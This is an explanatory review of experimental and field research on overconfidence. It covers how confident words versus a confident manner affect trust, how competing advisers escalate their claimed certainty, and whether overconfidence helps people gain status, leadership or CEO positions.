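In the studies Tenney led, witnesses said how sure they were. People in groups rarely do that and mostly convey confidence through competence cues such as a firm voice. Kennedy and colleagues also used voice and posture when they varied confidence in their experiments. Tenney joined Anderson, Moore and others to test whether this difference explained the conflicting results.

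They hypothesized that a confident manner gives people plausible deniability. If someone says "I did better than most people" and comes near the bottom, everyone can see that he was wrong, but if he only leans back in his chair and speaks up, nobody can say exactly what he was claiming, or whether it was about the task at all.

In Experiment 1A, 444 online participants practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose between two partners for a round in which the pair's combined score would affect their chances of winning $50. Some participants read what each candidate had said about his practice round. The confident candidate said he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched half-minute videos in which the candidates, played by actors, talked only about topics such as where they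 were from. The confident one spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

Tenney and colleagues repeated this with 201 people and an age-guessing task, then with 311 people and female actors (Experiment 1B). Experiment 2 used 256 students, some of whom met the candidates in person, and both candidates turned out to have average scores. The table shows the share of participants who chose the confident candidate.

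| Experiment | How candidates expressed confidence | Before results | After results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | In words | 68% | 40% |
| 1A | By manner | 69% | 67% |
| Repeat of 1A | In words | 59% | 36% |
| Repeat of 1A | By manner | 69% | 66% |
| 1B | In words | 69% | 38% |
| 1B | By manner | 71% | 66% |
| 2 | In words | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | By manner | 66% | 65% |

Before people saw the results, confident words and a confident manner helped candidates about equally. Afterwards, most people abandoned the candidate who had made a confident claim, but about two thirds still wanted the one who had only looked confident.

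Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how much they wanted each candidate as a partner. The candidate who had claimed to do well ended 0.29 standard deviations below his cautious rival in Experiment 1A and 0.63 below in Experiment 2. The candidate with the confident manner ended 0.28 standard deviations above his cautious rival in Experiment 1A and 0.34 above in Experiment 2.

These ratings complicate the claim that people punished the boast. In Experiment 1A, the two confident candidates ended up with almost the same rating, 2.80 for the one who expressed confidence in words and 2.82 for the one who expressed it through his manner. The cautious candidate who had predicted a poor score stayed at 3.19 when his prediction came true, while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. Experiment 1B had the same pattern, with the confident candidates at 2.89 and 2.87 and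 the cautious ones at 3.31 and 2.64. Much of the reversal therefore came from people giving credit to a rival who had been frank about his weakness. Without such a rival, the boaster might have lost little by putting his confidence into words.

Experiment 2 is better evidence of punishment. The rating of the candidate who had boasted fell by 0.89, about twice as much as the confident-looking candidate's, which fell by 0.41. The cautious candidate had predicted a below-average score, and his rating rose by 0.32 when his score turned out to be average. Calibration alone doesn't easily explain this rise, because he had misjudged himself too, although his error was smaller than the boaster's.

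### When people can tell what the confidence was about

Experiment 3 tested deniability directly. Its 462 participants went through the procedure of Experiment 1A, but after seeing the poor results, they read that both candidates said they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how believable each candidate was, again from 1 to 6. The candidate who had only looked confident scored 3.63, and the one who had claimed to do well scored 2.33, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

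The results so far could also mean that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive a confident person for failing. Experiment 4 was designed to distinguish this explanation from the earlier one. All 536 participants in the analysis watched a man tap at a tablet for about twenty seconds, apparently in silence, either nodding and moving fluidly or shaking his head and hesitating. Some believed he was doing the emotion test and others believed he was rating products online, but the performances were the same. If people simply forgive anyone with a confident manner, what they believed he was doing shouldn't matter.

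The confident candidate's poor test score hurt him more when people could connect his confident manner to that result. Among participants who thought they had watched him rating products, the share who chose him fell from 77% before they heard the score to 63% afterwards. Among those who thought they had watched him take the test, it fell from 83% to 47%. In this second group, the remaining gap between the two candidates was too small to distinguish from chance, so he had lost his advantage without clearly falling behind.

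The earlier invented example shows why this could be a sensible reaction. Suppose a speaker's manner reflects only his general temperament, so that skilled speakers are wrong 40% of the time and unskilled speakers 50% of the time, however confident they seem. An error then lowers the chance that a confident speaker is skilled from 0.67 to 0.62, since (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) is 0.62. That is still much higher than the 0.21 for a cautious speaker who makes an error. If the confident speaker's manner was instead about the specific claim he got wrong, the chance drops to 0.17. A listener who can't tell which applies should settle on a figure between 0.17 and 0.62.

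In Experiment 5, 302 students watched videos of two advisers who had each made two business decisions, and judged them. The confident adviser seemed sure of both decisions, and the cautious one seemed sure of only one. Each turned out to have been right once and wrong once. Some students watched with sound, some watched with sound and also read how confident each adviser said he was, and some watched without sound, so they could see that a man was confident but not what he was confident about.

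| What students saw | Thought the confident adviser was better, before results | After results | Believed him on a further decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound and stated confidence | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% | 57% |

Students who could hear what the advisers recommended turned against the confident one after his mistake, especially when deciding whom to believe next. Students who watched the silent video didn't turn against him, but they no longer preferred him either, rating his competence 3.50 and the cautious adviser's 3.53. So in every experiment, people didn't penalize a confident manner they couldn't connect to a claim, but that manner didn't always bring a lasting gain.

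This helps explain why the groups that Kennedy and colleagues studied didn't punish overconfidence. Members learned how well the others had done, but most had probably never said aloud how well they expected to do. Because those studies dealt mainly with unspoken confidence, this explanation rests on the later experiments.

Whether people hold overconfidence against someone may depend on how clear his claim was, rather than on whether he made it in words or body language. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020), a study of promises, disputes the view that people hold speakers more accountable for what they say explicitly than for what they imply. Experiment 4 fits with this, since people held a nod against a candidate when they knew what he was nodding about. Vague words can also protect a speaker. Nobody can check a chief executive's claim that a merger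 is "transformational", but they can check a promise to save £40 million by March. Tenney and colleagues add that an exposed person can attack the evidence, for example by calling the test inaccurate.

### Why people still trust a confident manner

Deniability is a problem for the idea that confidence works as a guarantee. If people can look confident without being penalized when they fail, listeners ought to ignore how confident they look. Yet in Experiment 1A, a confident manner gave a candidate almost as large an initial lead as a confident claim did (1.05 points against 1.20).

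Tenney and colleagues suggest some reasons why a confident manner might remain a partly reliable signal. Many people are uncomfortable acting more confident than they feel, some are bad at it, and those who succeed may find that others expect too much of them. If most people who look confident have some reason to be, trusting them is reasonable on average, and those who have no such reason can benefit from that trust.

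The experiments can't show whether those exceptions hold false beliefs about themselves. The confident candidates and advisers were actors or written statements, so participants rewarded or punished only how they acted and what they said. In practice, exposure may be harder on sincere believers than on people who only act confident. A person who knows he is bluffing can avoid claims that others could check, but someone who thinks she will finish by Friday has no reason not to say so.

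The judges were also strangers to the people they judged and saw only one failure. Colleagues who have watched someone for years may recognise that he looks just as sure when he is wrong, which would remove much of his deniability. They may also have other reasons to keep working with him.

Even reliable punishment might not make people less overconfident. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) reports four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, and finds that advisers display overconfidence to promote themselves even when others punish it. Whether they lose clients depends on how clients choose when they can see several advisers' records and choose again.

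## Advisers competing for clients in the laboratory

Suppose four analysts are each right 70% of the time. They honestly estimate their own accuracy at 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%, so on average they are neither overconfident nor underconfident. A client who can't test them hires the one who sounds surest, expecting 80% accuracy but getting 70%. By choosing on confidence, he hired the analyst who overestimated her accuracy the most.

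Suppose the other analysts find out why they lost. The one who said 75% can win the client next time by saying 85%, and her rival can answer with 90%. If clients always pick the highest number and analysts aren't penalized for errors, the claims keep rising until all four analysts say 100%. Each then gets a quarter of the work, the same share as if all four had correctly said 70%.

An adviser without rivals has less reason to exaggerate. If a client will buy from anyone who claims to be at least 75% sure, a lone adviser who is 70% sure gains by saying 75%, but gains nothing more by saying 90%.

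Clients can slow the escalation by remembering mistakes. Suppose two advisers, each right 70% of the time, sound equally confident and split a client's business evenly. If one of them raises his claim, he gets the next fee for certain instead of half the time, which is worth half a fee. But he is wrong 30% of the time. If the client checks with probability c, and a confident error costs him L more future fees than a cautious one would, exaggerating pays as long as

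0.5 > 0.3 × c × L.

If the client always checks, exaggeration stops being profitable once a confident error costs the adviser about 1.7 extra fees. That threshold rises to about 13 if the client checks one time in eight.

### A market for guesses

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran three experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. A *New Scientist* article on an early version (reposted by the blog Crossing Wall Street in 2009 as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*) says that volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked.

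From the start, the more confident advisers found more buyers. Over the rounds, advisers gave more and more precise answers. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice.

Practice alone can't easily explain the escalation, because a lone adviser would have had the same practice. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident with or without rivals, and that overconfidence helped them sell in both cases, but competition made them more overconfident. The extra confidence is probably overstatement, since having rivals doesn't make anyone better at guessing weights. Their overconfidence without rivals may have been partly sincere. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) expect advisers to share the general tendency towards overprecision, and say some may also exaggerate knowingly because they believe it benefits them.

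In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Moore pointed out that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people tend to give narrower answers about subjects they know well. In the third experiment, the advisers differed in quality, so confidence could in principle have guided buyers to the better ones, but competition still drove up overconfidence.

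### Why extreme forecasts look good

Buyers in that market saw errors and still preferred confidence. Paul Price and Eric Stone had found a similar preference in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), using fictional advisers whose forecasts they controlled. In three experiments, college students compared two financial advisers who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. As *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes them, the two always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, but the overconfident adviser was 15 percentage points surer, saying 80%, for instance, when the other said 65%. Both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks.

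Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence led them to credit him with more correct forecasts. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

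The students could see the results, but an overconfident record can still look better than a calibrated one. To simplify the design, suppose the calibrated adviser always says 75% and the overconfident one always says 90%. On the 18 stocks they get right, the overconfident adviser's number is closer to the outcome. A student who asks after each stock which adviser came closer will count 18 wins for the overconfident adviser and 6 for the calibrated one.

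The calibrated adviser scores better only if the size of each miss counts. One standard method penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. A 75% forecast gets a penalty of 0.0625 when it is right and 0.5625 when it is wrong, while a 90% forecast gets 0.01 and 0.81. Over the 24 stocks, the calibrated adviser's penalties add up to 4.50 and the overconfident adviser's to 5.04. Few people would notice such a small difference without calculating it.

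Sah and colleagues add that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing the better adviser, so they had little reason to choose carefully. The students may also have liked forecasts that separated good stocks sharply from bad ones.

Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a higher need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. This seems to conflict with Palmeira and Heath's finding that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert. The findings may differ because people who enjoy thinking hard don't necessarily stop to question a first impression.

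### When clients look at the record

Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could check whether an adviser was right. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to fourteen ten-pound ranges. More accurate estimates improved their chances of winning $100. Each person could revise their estimates after getting advice from one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them. People learned the true weight after each one.

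In the second study, 377 people did a similar task with five photographs. Roughly a third of them learned for free how accurate their adviser had been. The table shows how people who got this free feedback in each study rated their adviser's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, first study | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong, first study | 2.23 | 2.84 |
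| Always right, second study | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong, second study | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by less than it lowered an inaccurate one's. In the first study, it added 0.33 to the rating of an adviser who was always right and subtracted 0.61 from that of one who was always wrong. An adviser unsure which he would be would need at least a 65% chance of being right before confidence raised his expected rating. By the same calculation, the threshold in the second study was about 81%. When records are free and this clear, an adviser who wants to seem credible should sound sure only when he has good reason to be.

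The researchers also measured influence, as the share of the distance between their own first estimate and the adviser's that people moved. With free feedback, accuracy determined influence and confidence made no clear difference. In the first study, people later moved 84% of the way towards an adviser who had been right and 54% towards one who had been wrong. An adviser who had made five straight errors therefore still had considerable influence, perhaps because people believed he had seen better photographs.

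The other participants in the second study got no feedback, or had to pay one lottery ticket for it each time. Confidence then had much more influence:

| Feedback on the adviser | Movement towards confident adviser | Movement towards cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket each time | 77% | 54% |

The gap with free feedback could be due to chance, but the other two were too large for that. People who had no feedback rated confident advisers 3.54 for credibility, well below the 4.41 given by people who knew their confident advisers were right. But both groups followed the advice equally closely.

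When feedback cost a ticket, people bought it only 22% of the time. This may have been partly sensible, because a photograph could earn them at most two tickets, and the feedback came after they had settled their estimate, so it could help only with later photographs.

The wish to save money doesn't explain why people checked cautious advisers more often than confident ones. They bought feedback an average of 1.58 times out of five on a cautious adviser, but only 0.63 times on a confident one. The second figure is about one check in eight. At that rate, exaggeration in the earlier invented example was profitable unless a confident error cost about 13 fees. Sounding certain gives an adviser more influence and also makes people less likely to check.

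People who bought feedback moved equally far towards confident and cautious advisers, while those who didn't moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards cautious ones. But people chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

### How advisers respond to clients and rivals

Price and Stone, and Sah and colleagues, studied clients, using invented advisers. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) studied the advisers in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*. In their game, a client looked for a coin in one of two urns. Two advisers briefly saw a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions gave the odds of the coin being in each urn. Each adviser recommended an urn and said how certain they were, and everyone saw both recommendations. The client opened the urn recommended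 by his chosen adviser, and everyone saw what was inside. The client then chose an adviser for the next round.

Across three groups, 119 people played against a computer-controlled rival for the favour of a computer-controlled client. On average, they claimed more certainty than the grid justified. They claimed more when the client had picked the rival than when it had picked them, and most of all when they had been outperforming the rival but the client ignored them. Hertz and colleagues found that claimed certainty was also highest in that situation when 48 people played in groups of three, with humans in every role.

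The average overstatement might be partly sincere, since advisers saw the grid for only half a second and could have misread it. But misreading doesn't explain why the same person claimed more after losing the client. The advisers adjusted their reports to their standing with the client, and many did so without a financial motive, since only the online group earned a bonus each time the client picked them. The adjustment was small, however, at about 0.28 standard deviations, and about a third of participants did the opposite, expressing more confidence when the client chose them.

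In a follow-up, *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, advisers could give up some of their pay to improve their chances of selection. Advisers who felt more competent were willing to give up more. Someone who overrates her skill might therefore compete harder for a client, so false belief could matter even in a game about what advisers report.

*Blend in or stand out* (Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz, 2022) tested whether advisers match a rival's confidence. In a similar game, participants faced a computer-controlled rival who was always highly confident (63 people), always hesitant (59) or calibrated (65). Participants matched the confident rival's confidence. When the rival was hesitant, more socially anxious participants lowered their confidence to match, but those with low social anxiety did not.

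The computer-controlled rivals kept to their own level of confidence whatever the participants did, so this experiment shows only one step of an escalation. In another version, advisers claimed less certainty when they knew that the rival had seen more of the evidence.

Matching can affect what people believe as well as what they report. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues found in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* that people randomly assigned to work together became similarly overconfident about how they ranked. Sincere overconfidence can do damage even when nobody has a reason to mislead. In Grabova's *Confidence and Communication* (2023), two senders informed a receiver whose interests they shared. The more skilled sender had more accurate information and should have been the one to report it, but senders who overrated their skill could fail to inform the receiver.

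### What made accuracy count

Competition for clients doesn't always make advice worse. In the experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers with a conflict of interest gave little self-serving advice when they could build reputations and clients used those reputations to choose among them. When the researchers added disclosure, self-serving advice appeared in a form that clients found hard to detect. Advisers in these experiments could slant their recommendations but not overstate their certainty. Still, the result suggests that competition can reward honesty if clients choose advisers by track record.

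Clients need to see advisers' records to tell good advisers from bad ones. Without feedback, participants in Sah and colleagues' study couldn't tell them apart, and gave confident advisers more influence. The records also have to be cheap, because a price of one lottery ticket was enough to restore much of the advantage of confidence.

Advisers' records also have to be easy to compare. Price and Stone's students saw both advisers' forecasts for the same stocks, but would have had to weigh the size of every miss to find the better adviser. Sah and colleagues' participants only had to notice that someone was always right or always wrong. Few real advisers have a record that simple. Researchers could test whether a summary helps by rerunning Radzevick and Moore's market with each adviser's average penalty displayed beside his stated confidence.

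Clients who know an adviser's record can also correct for exaggeration. If an adviser says "95%" and such claims come true 75% of the time, a client can read his "95%" as 75%. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a 2026 study of repeated advice, holds that if adviser and client are about equally accurate, the adviser's average confidence shouldn't affect his influence, and the client should rescale that confidence before comparing individual judgements. Participants needed roughly the first third of each block of trials to learn what an adviser was like, and clients who hire an adviser only once can't learn this way.

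Rescaling also works only while advisers sound surer of some claims than others. If competition drives them all to say "100%" every time, clients can learn how often each adviser is right overall, but not which claims to doubt.

Palmeira and Heath found that when an adviser makes several predictions, people take variation in his confidence as a sign of expertise. He can seem more expert by lowering his average confidence while varying it more. An honest adviser who is 60% confident about a hard question and 95% confident about an easy one could therefore compete with someone who always claims to be certain. But a bluffer could vary his confidence at random, and clients would need to see his results to catch him.

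## Hiring, promotion and influence outside the laboratory

Employers often choose managers on little more than an interview and a short record, and they may keep a bad choice for years, whereas a client in an advice experiment can switch advisers after one bad round. If employers mistake overconfidence for ability, it could help people get jobs and positions of power. Researchers have looked for this effect in interviews, schools, workplaces and boardrooms. They can rarely assign confidence at random in these settings, so they learn more about who has influence than about how those people gained it.

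### Social class and a job interview

Belmi, Neale and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, asked whether overconfidence helps people from the upper classes stay there. Their four studies covered 152,661 people, nearly 99% of them small-business owners in Mexico who played a memory game while applying for a loan. In every study, people took a test and then guessed how they ranked against the others. Belmi and colleagues compared people's overplacement with several measures of class, including where they placed themselves on a ladder representing society. The table shows the correlations when overconfidence is measured as a residual, meaning confidence with test performance held constant.

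| Study | People | Self-placed class | Income | Own education | Parents' education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican business owners, memory game | 150,949 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 | – |
| American adults, reasoning test | 433 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| American adults, trivia | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| American students, trivia | 279 | 0.26 | 0.23 | – | 0.22 |
| All studies pooled | | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

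Overconfidence is most clearly linked to the social class people feel they belong to. But people rate this themselves, and someone who overrates their performance in a memory game may also overrate their place in society. The links with income and education are weaker, and the pooled estimate for a person's own education is consistent with no link.

In Mexico, the result for income also depends on the method. For each step up an eight-step scale of business revenue, owners placed themselves 1.15 percentile points higher, but their real rank was 3.27 points higher. By a simple difference score, richer owners were therefore *less* overconfident than poorer ones. The residual reverses this because self-placement in this sample rose by only about 0.15 points for each point of real rank. At that rate, a real rank 3.27 points higher predicts a self-placement about half a point higher, so the remaining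 two thirds of a point counts as overconfidence. Belmi and colleagues distrust the difference scores, partly because more than a fifth of the owners got every question right and had little room to overrate themselves. But the residual can't show that rich owners overrated themselves.

The owners may also have exaggerated their confidence somewhat because they wanted a loan. On average they placed themselves at the 82nd percentile, and they had no obvious way of knowing that the lender ignored the ranking question when it decided on loans.

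The trivia study of 1,000 American adults is better evidence because Belmi and colleagues published their predictions and analysis plan in advance and chose questions on which people of higher class did no better than others. This time, both the residual and the difference score showed that people of higher class were more overconfident. People's guesses about their rank had almost no relation to their real rank (a correlation of 0.05), so those who ranked themselves high had little reason to.

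Belmi and colleagues think that people of higher social class overrate themselves partly because they care more about rank. In the same study, the desire for rank correlated at 0.30 with the class people placed themselves in and at 0.27 with overconfidence. As in the earlier work on wanting status, cause and effect could be reversed, with overconfidence increasing the desire for rank.

A week after the trivia game, 237 of the 279 students came back in business dress for a mock job interview. They imagined applying to be a regional manager at Samsung, and had five minutes to prepare a reply to a journalist who said that many customers had lost trust in the company. Then 951 online judges each watched one of the 236 usable videos and rated how competent the applicant seemed and whether they would hire him or her. The judges knew nothing else about the applicants.

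More overconfident students seemed more competent, and the reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.20. Trivia scores made no difference to how competent students seemed. Because self-placed class and overconfidence had a correlation of 0.26, a student one standard deviation higher in self-placed class would seem only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.20 × 0.26) more competent because of overconfidence.

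A disadvantage of that size could still add up over many interviews, but it is too small to detect in 236 videos. Judges were somewhat more willing to hire students who placed themselves higher in society, by 0.11 points out of 7 for each rung of the ladder. This link became uncertain once Belmi and colleagues controlled for personality, attractiveness and other factors. The study suggests one way class could influence hiring, but students from richer or better-educated families did not get reliably better hiring ratings.

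It is also unclear whether the judges made a mistake. They were choosing a manager who could face the press, but the only measure of "actual competence" was a trivia test, with questions on facts such as the common name for ascorbic acid. Students who thought they had done well on the test may simply have given better speeches. To find out whether confidence misled the judges, someone would have to measure how well the students could do the job.

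### Groups whose members know one another

Unlike the interview judges, who saw each applicant give a single speech, classmates see one another every day. Researchers followed 894 students at a private boys' school in Australia for a year to see whether overconfidence affected their popularity. In two surveys, the boys ranked themselves against their classmates in intelligence and sport, and named up to ten close friends at the school. The school supplied grades, scores on a reasoning test, and results for sprinting, jumping and other exercises. On average, the boys placed themselves at about the 72nd percentile for intelligence and the 70th for sport.

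In the first survey, boys who overrated their intelligence were named as friends by fewer schoolmates. A year later, this overconfidence had made them neither more nor less popular. But boys who had overrated their sporting ability had become more popular. More schoolmates now named them as friends, and more of their friends were friends with each other.

This result is surprising because athletic performance is easy to see. Teenage boys may be impressed by athletic confidence even when the athlete is ordinary, or they may see no reason to challenge a friend's good opinion of himself. The overconfident boys might also have known something that the fitness tests missed, such as having just made a team, but that seems less likely because their athletic results did not improve more than other boys' over the year.

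The gain lasted longer than the seven weeks the MBA teams worked together, but it was a gain in friendship, and a boy can be popular without influencing what his friends do. The researchers tested seven measures of popularity for each of the two kinds of overconfidence, and only three of the fourteen tests showed a gain over time. All three concerned sport and overlapped heavily, so they count as roughly one finding.

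In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, the hierarchies of community groups in Cornwall were unrelated to members' scores on a general-knowledge quiz, but members still tended to choose the highest individual scorer to represent them. After answering the quiz together, they voted in secret for someone to answer a bonus round alone, with £500 for the group whose representative did best. Nobody had seen the individual scores, yet a member who had got about four more of the 40 questions right had roughly twice the odds of nomination.

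Overconfidence did not predict who had prestige, who seemed dominant or who won the nomination. This limits how far the laboratory result applies. During the group quiz, members heard who knew things and who was guessing, and they had money at stake in the choice. A rowing club also had no reason to make its best quiz player captain, so the lack of a link between knowledge and standing doesn't mean the group had misjudged anyone.

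Still, there were only 30 groups, and each nominated one person. The estimated effect of overconfidence on nomination was positive but very uncertain, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. The groups also appear to have made at least one error, since they nominated women less often than men although the women had scored as well.

### Who asks to lead

Candidates for most offices have to put themselves forward, and overconfident people may do so more often. To test this in *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions*, Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom (2024) offered 155 online workers the chance to lead a team in a later study. Leaders would earn double pay, but applicants had to go through a half-hour selection procedure that only 5% would pass, and the rest would not be paid for their time.

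On an earlier knowledge quiz, the 55 applicants' confidence had exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for those who declined to apply. Someone ten points more overconfident had about 57% higher odds of applying.

They might have applied for the money or because they overestimated their chances of selection. Mayoral and colleagues therefore gave another 156 people a free choice between leading and following, with no extra pay and no competition. Even then, the more overconfident people were, the more they preferred to lead (a correlation of 0.30) and the more likely they were to think that the role of leader matched their abilities (0.36). Mayoral and colleagues suggest that people look for positions that confirm what they already believe about themselves.

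The same article examines whether overconfident people rely on dominance rather than prestige. In one study, 165 people imagined leading a team with three subordinates and dividing a $4,000 bonus. An even split would have given the leader $1,000, but the average person kept $1,365, and people kept about $100 more for each extra ten points of overconfidence. That is evidence of selfishness, or perhaps of a sincere belief that their own work was worth more, but it is little evidence of whether they would intimidate anyone.

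A study of 205 employees and their supervisors came closer to real working life. Overconfident employees described themselves as slightly more dominant (0.13) and no more prestigious, but their supervisors didn't see them as more dominant overall. The supervisors also guessed how far each employee would rise in society over the next five to ten years, and overconfidence had no direct link to these guesses. Mayoral and colleagues report an indirect link through self-described dominance, but multiplying its two steps gives only about 0.02 (0.13 × 0.14). In an analysis the researchers had not planned, supervisors expected employees they saw as dominant to rise further only if they also thought highly of those employees' skills.

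Together with Belotelova and Martin's finding that socially dominant people are surer of their decisions but no more accurate, these results make it plausible that the same people are often both dominant and overconfident. They don't yet show that overconfident people rise at work by being dominant.

Appearing to want status can also lower a person's status. Choi and Anderson described a hard-working, pleasant colleague to 606 people and varied only the reason given for the colleague's behaviour. The average status rating was 4.79 out of 7 when the colleague wanted admiration, 5.91 when the colleague wanted to achieve things, and 5.87 when no motive was given. In a later experiment, a new employee who wanted status in order to help the team was rated higher than one who wanted it for himself, but still lower than one whose motives were not mentioned (4.68 against 5.37).

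The penalty for obviously wanting to be in charge may matter more for informal status than for formal power. In a team with no appointed leader, the one member who obviously wants to run things stands out. Everyone on a shortlist has shown that they want the job, so wanting it doesn't count against any one candidate.

### How risk-taking wins promotions

A company can also favour overconfident people without being impressed by their manner. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which managers compete to become chief executive. The overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they take more of it. They sometimes make investments that destroy value, yet they are more likely than rational managers to get the top job, even when the board is trying to maximise the company's value.

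The biggest successes usually come from big risks. Suppose a company has 100 equally able managers, 20 of them overconfident and 80 more cautious. Results in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 2 for the overconfident managers and 1 for the cautious ones. The table shows the expected number of managers in each group whose results would exceed various thresholds.

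| Result above | Overconfident managers (of 20) | Other managers (of 80) | Overconfident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 93% |

The 20 overconfident managers make up a fifth of the company and a fifth of those with above-average results, but about 93% of those with results above 3. If the board promotes the single best performer, it will choose one of them nearly nine times in ten. They also account for 93% of results below −3, but a board looking for a winner doesn't promote the managers with those results.

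Even if the overconfident managers took bad risks, so that their results averaged −0.5 instead of 0, they would still produce about 88% of the results above 3. Averaging results over ten independent years doesn't necessarily help, because it shrinks both groups' spreads by the same proportion, and the top average is as likely as before to belong to an overconfident manager. The board would do better to look at how widely each manager's results vary, or at what could have gone wrong.

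In this example, the managers' belief affects their promotion through the projects they choose, so they don't have to seem competent, speak first or adopt a confident posture. A manager who fully understood the risks and took them anyway would have the same chance of promotion. Tournaments like this one reward risk-taking, and overconfident people benefit only because they take more risk than they realise.

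### When a little overconfidence helps

In Goel and Thakor's model, a board can benefit from choosing a somewhat overconfident chief executive. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a chief executive's career is tied to one. A risk-averse chief executive may therefore reject a good project because it might fail, while one who underestimates the risk is more willing to accept it.

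Here is an invented example of how this can help and then go too far. Past projects have lost an average of 2 million, and each new project has a report predicting its earnings. Because reports are unreliable, the correct weights are 0.3 for the report and 0.7 for past experience. Project A's report predicts 10 million, so its true expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, or 1.6 million. Project B's report predicts 3 million, so its true expected loss is 0.5 million. Each chief executive also subtracts something for risk, and accepts a project if the total is above zero.

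| Chief executive | Weight given to report | Subtracted for risk | Project A | Project B | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3 | 3.0 | −1.4, rejects | −3.5, rejects | 0 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0, accepts | −1.5, rejects | 1.6 |
| Very overconfident | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.3, accepts | 2.0, accepts | 1.1 |

A somewhat overconfident executive does best for shareholders because his excessive trust in the report offsets his excessive caution, whereas a very overconfident one accepts any project with a favourable report. In Goel and Thakor's model, too, a risk-averse chief executive's overconfidence raises the company's value only up to a point. Overconfident chief executives also invest too little in gathering information, presumably because they think they already know enough. The board fires chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid.

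The model predicts that overconfidence helps people get power, but that extreme overconfidence makes them likely to lose it. It doesn't support overconfidence in general, because a chief executive who isn't particularly risk-averse, or whose pay already encourages risk-taking, has no excess caution for overconfidence to offset.

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues cite this theory and empirical work by Pikulina and others for the claim that moderate confidence can improve decisions. This is weaker than a claim about overconfidence, since moderate confidence can be accurate. They also cite evidence that overconfidence encourages managers to invest in innovation.

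### Real chief executives

Chief executives don't usually take researchers' quizzes, so economists have to infer overconfidence from how executives behave. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate introduced the best-known measure, which uses executives' options to buy shares in their own company. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so he would normally cash in profitable options to reduce his risk. If he keeps them, he may be too optimistic about what the company will achieve under him.

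By measures of this kind, many chief executives are overconfident. Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives' investments depended more on their companies' available cash, and that these executives were more likely to make mergers that destroyed value. These results fit the model's prediction that overconfident executives sometimes invest badly, but they do not show whether overconfidence helped the executives gain power.

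Mature, low-risk companies tend to choose overconfident executives as chief executive, and those that do gain value and innovate more efficiently. Younger and riskier companies show no clear change in value after such a promotion. This pattern fits the idea that overconfidence is useful where it offsets too much caution. Overconfident chief executives are also more common in innovative industries.

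But the pattern can be explained without treating promotion as a reward for overconfidence. A cautious company that hires someone bold to change it is choosing him for what he will do, and need not think he is more able than the other candidates.

Holding on to options is also a doubtful measure of overconfidence. An executive might keep them because he has good private information about the company, or because owners expect him to keep a stake in it. He might also like risk while judging it accurately, in which case he would do just as well in Goel and Thakor's tournament, and researchers would wrongly count him as an overconfident winner.

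### Three routes to the same correlation

Suppose researchers find that 40% of managers in a large organisation are overconfident, compared with fewer than 20% of everyone else. Overconfidence may have helped the managers get promoted, but the difference could also arise because overconfident people apply more often or because managers become overconfident once they have the job.

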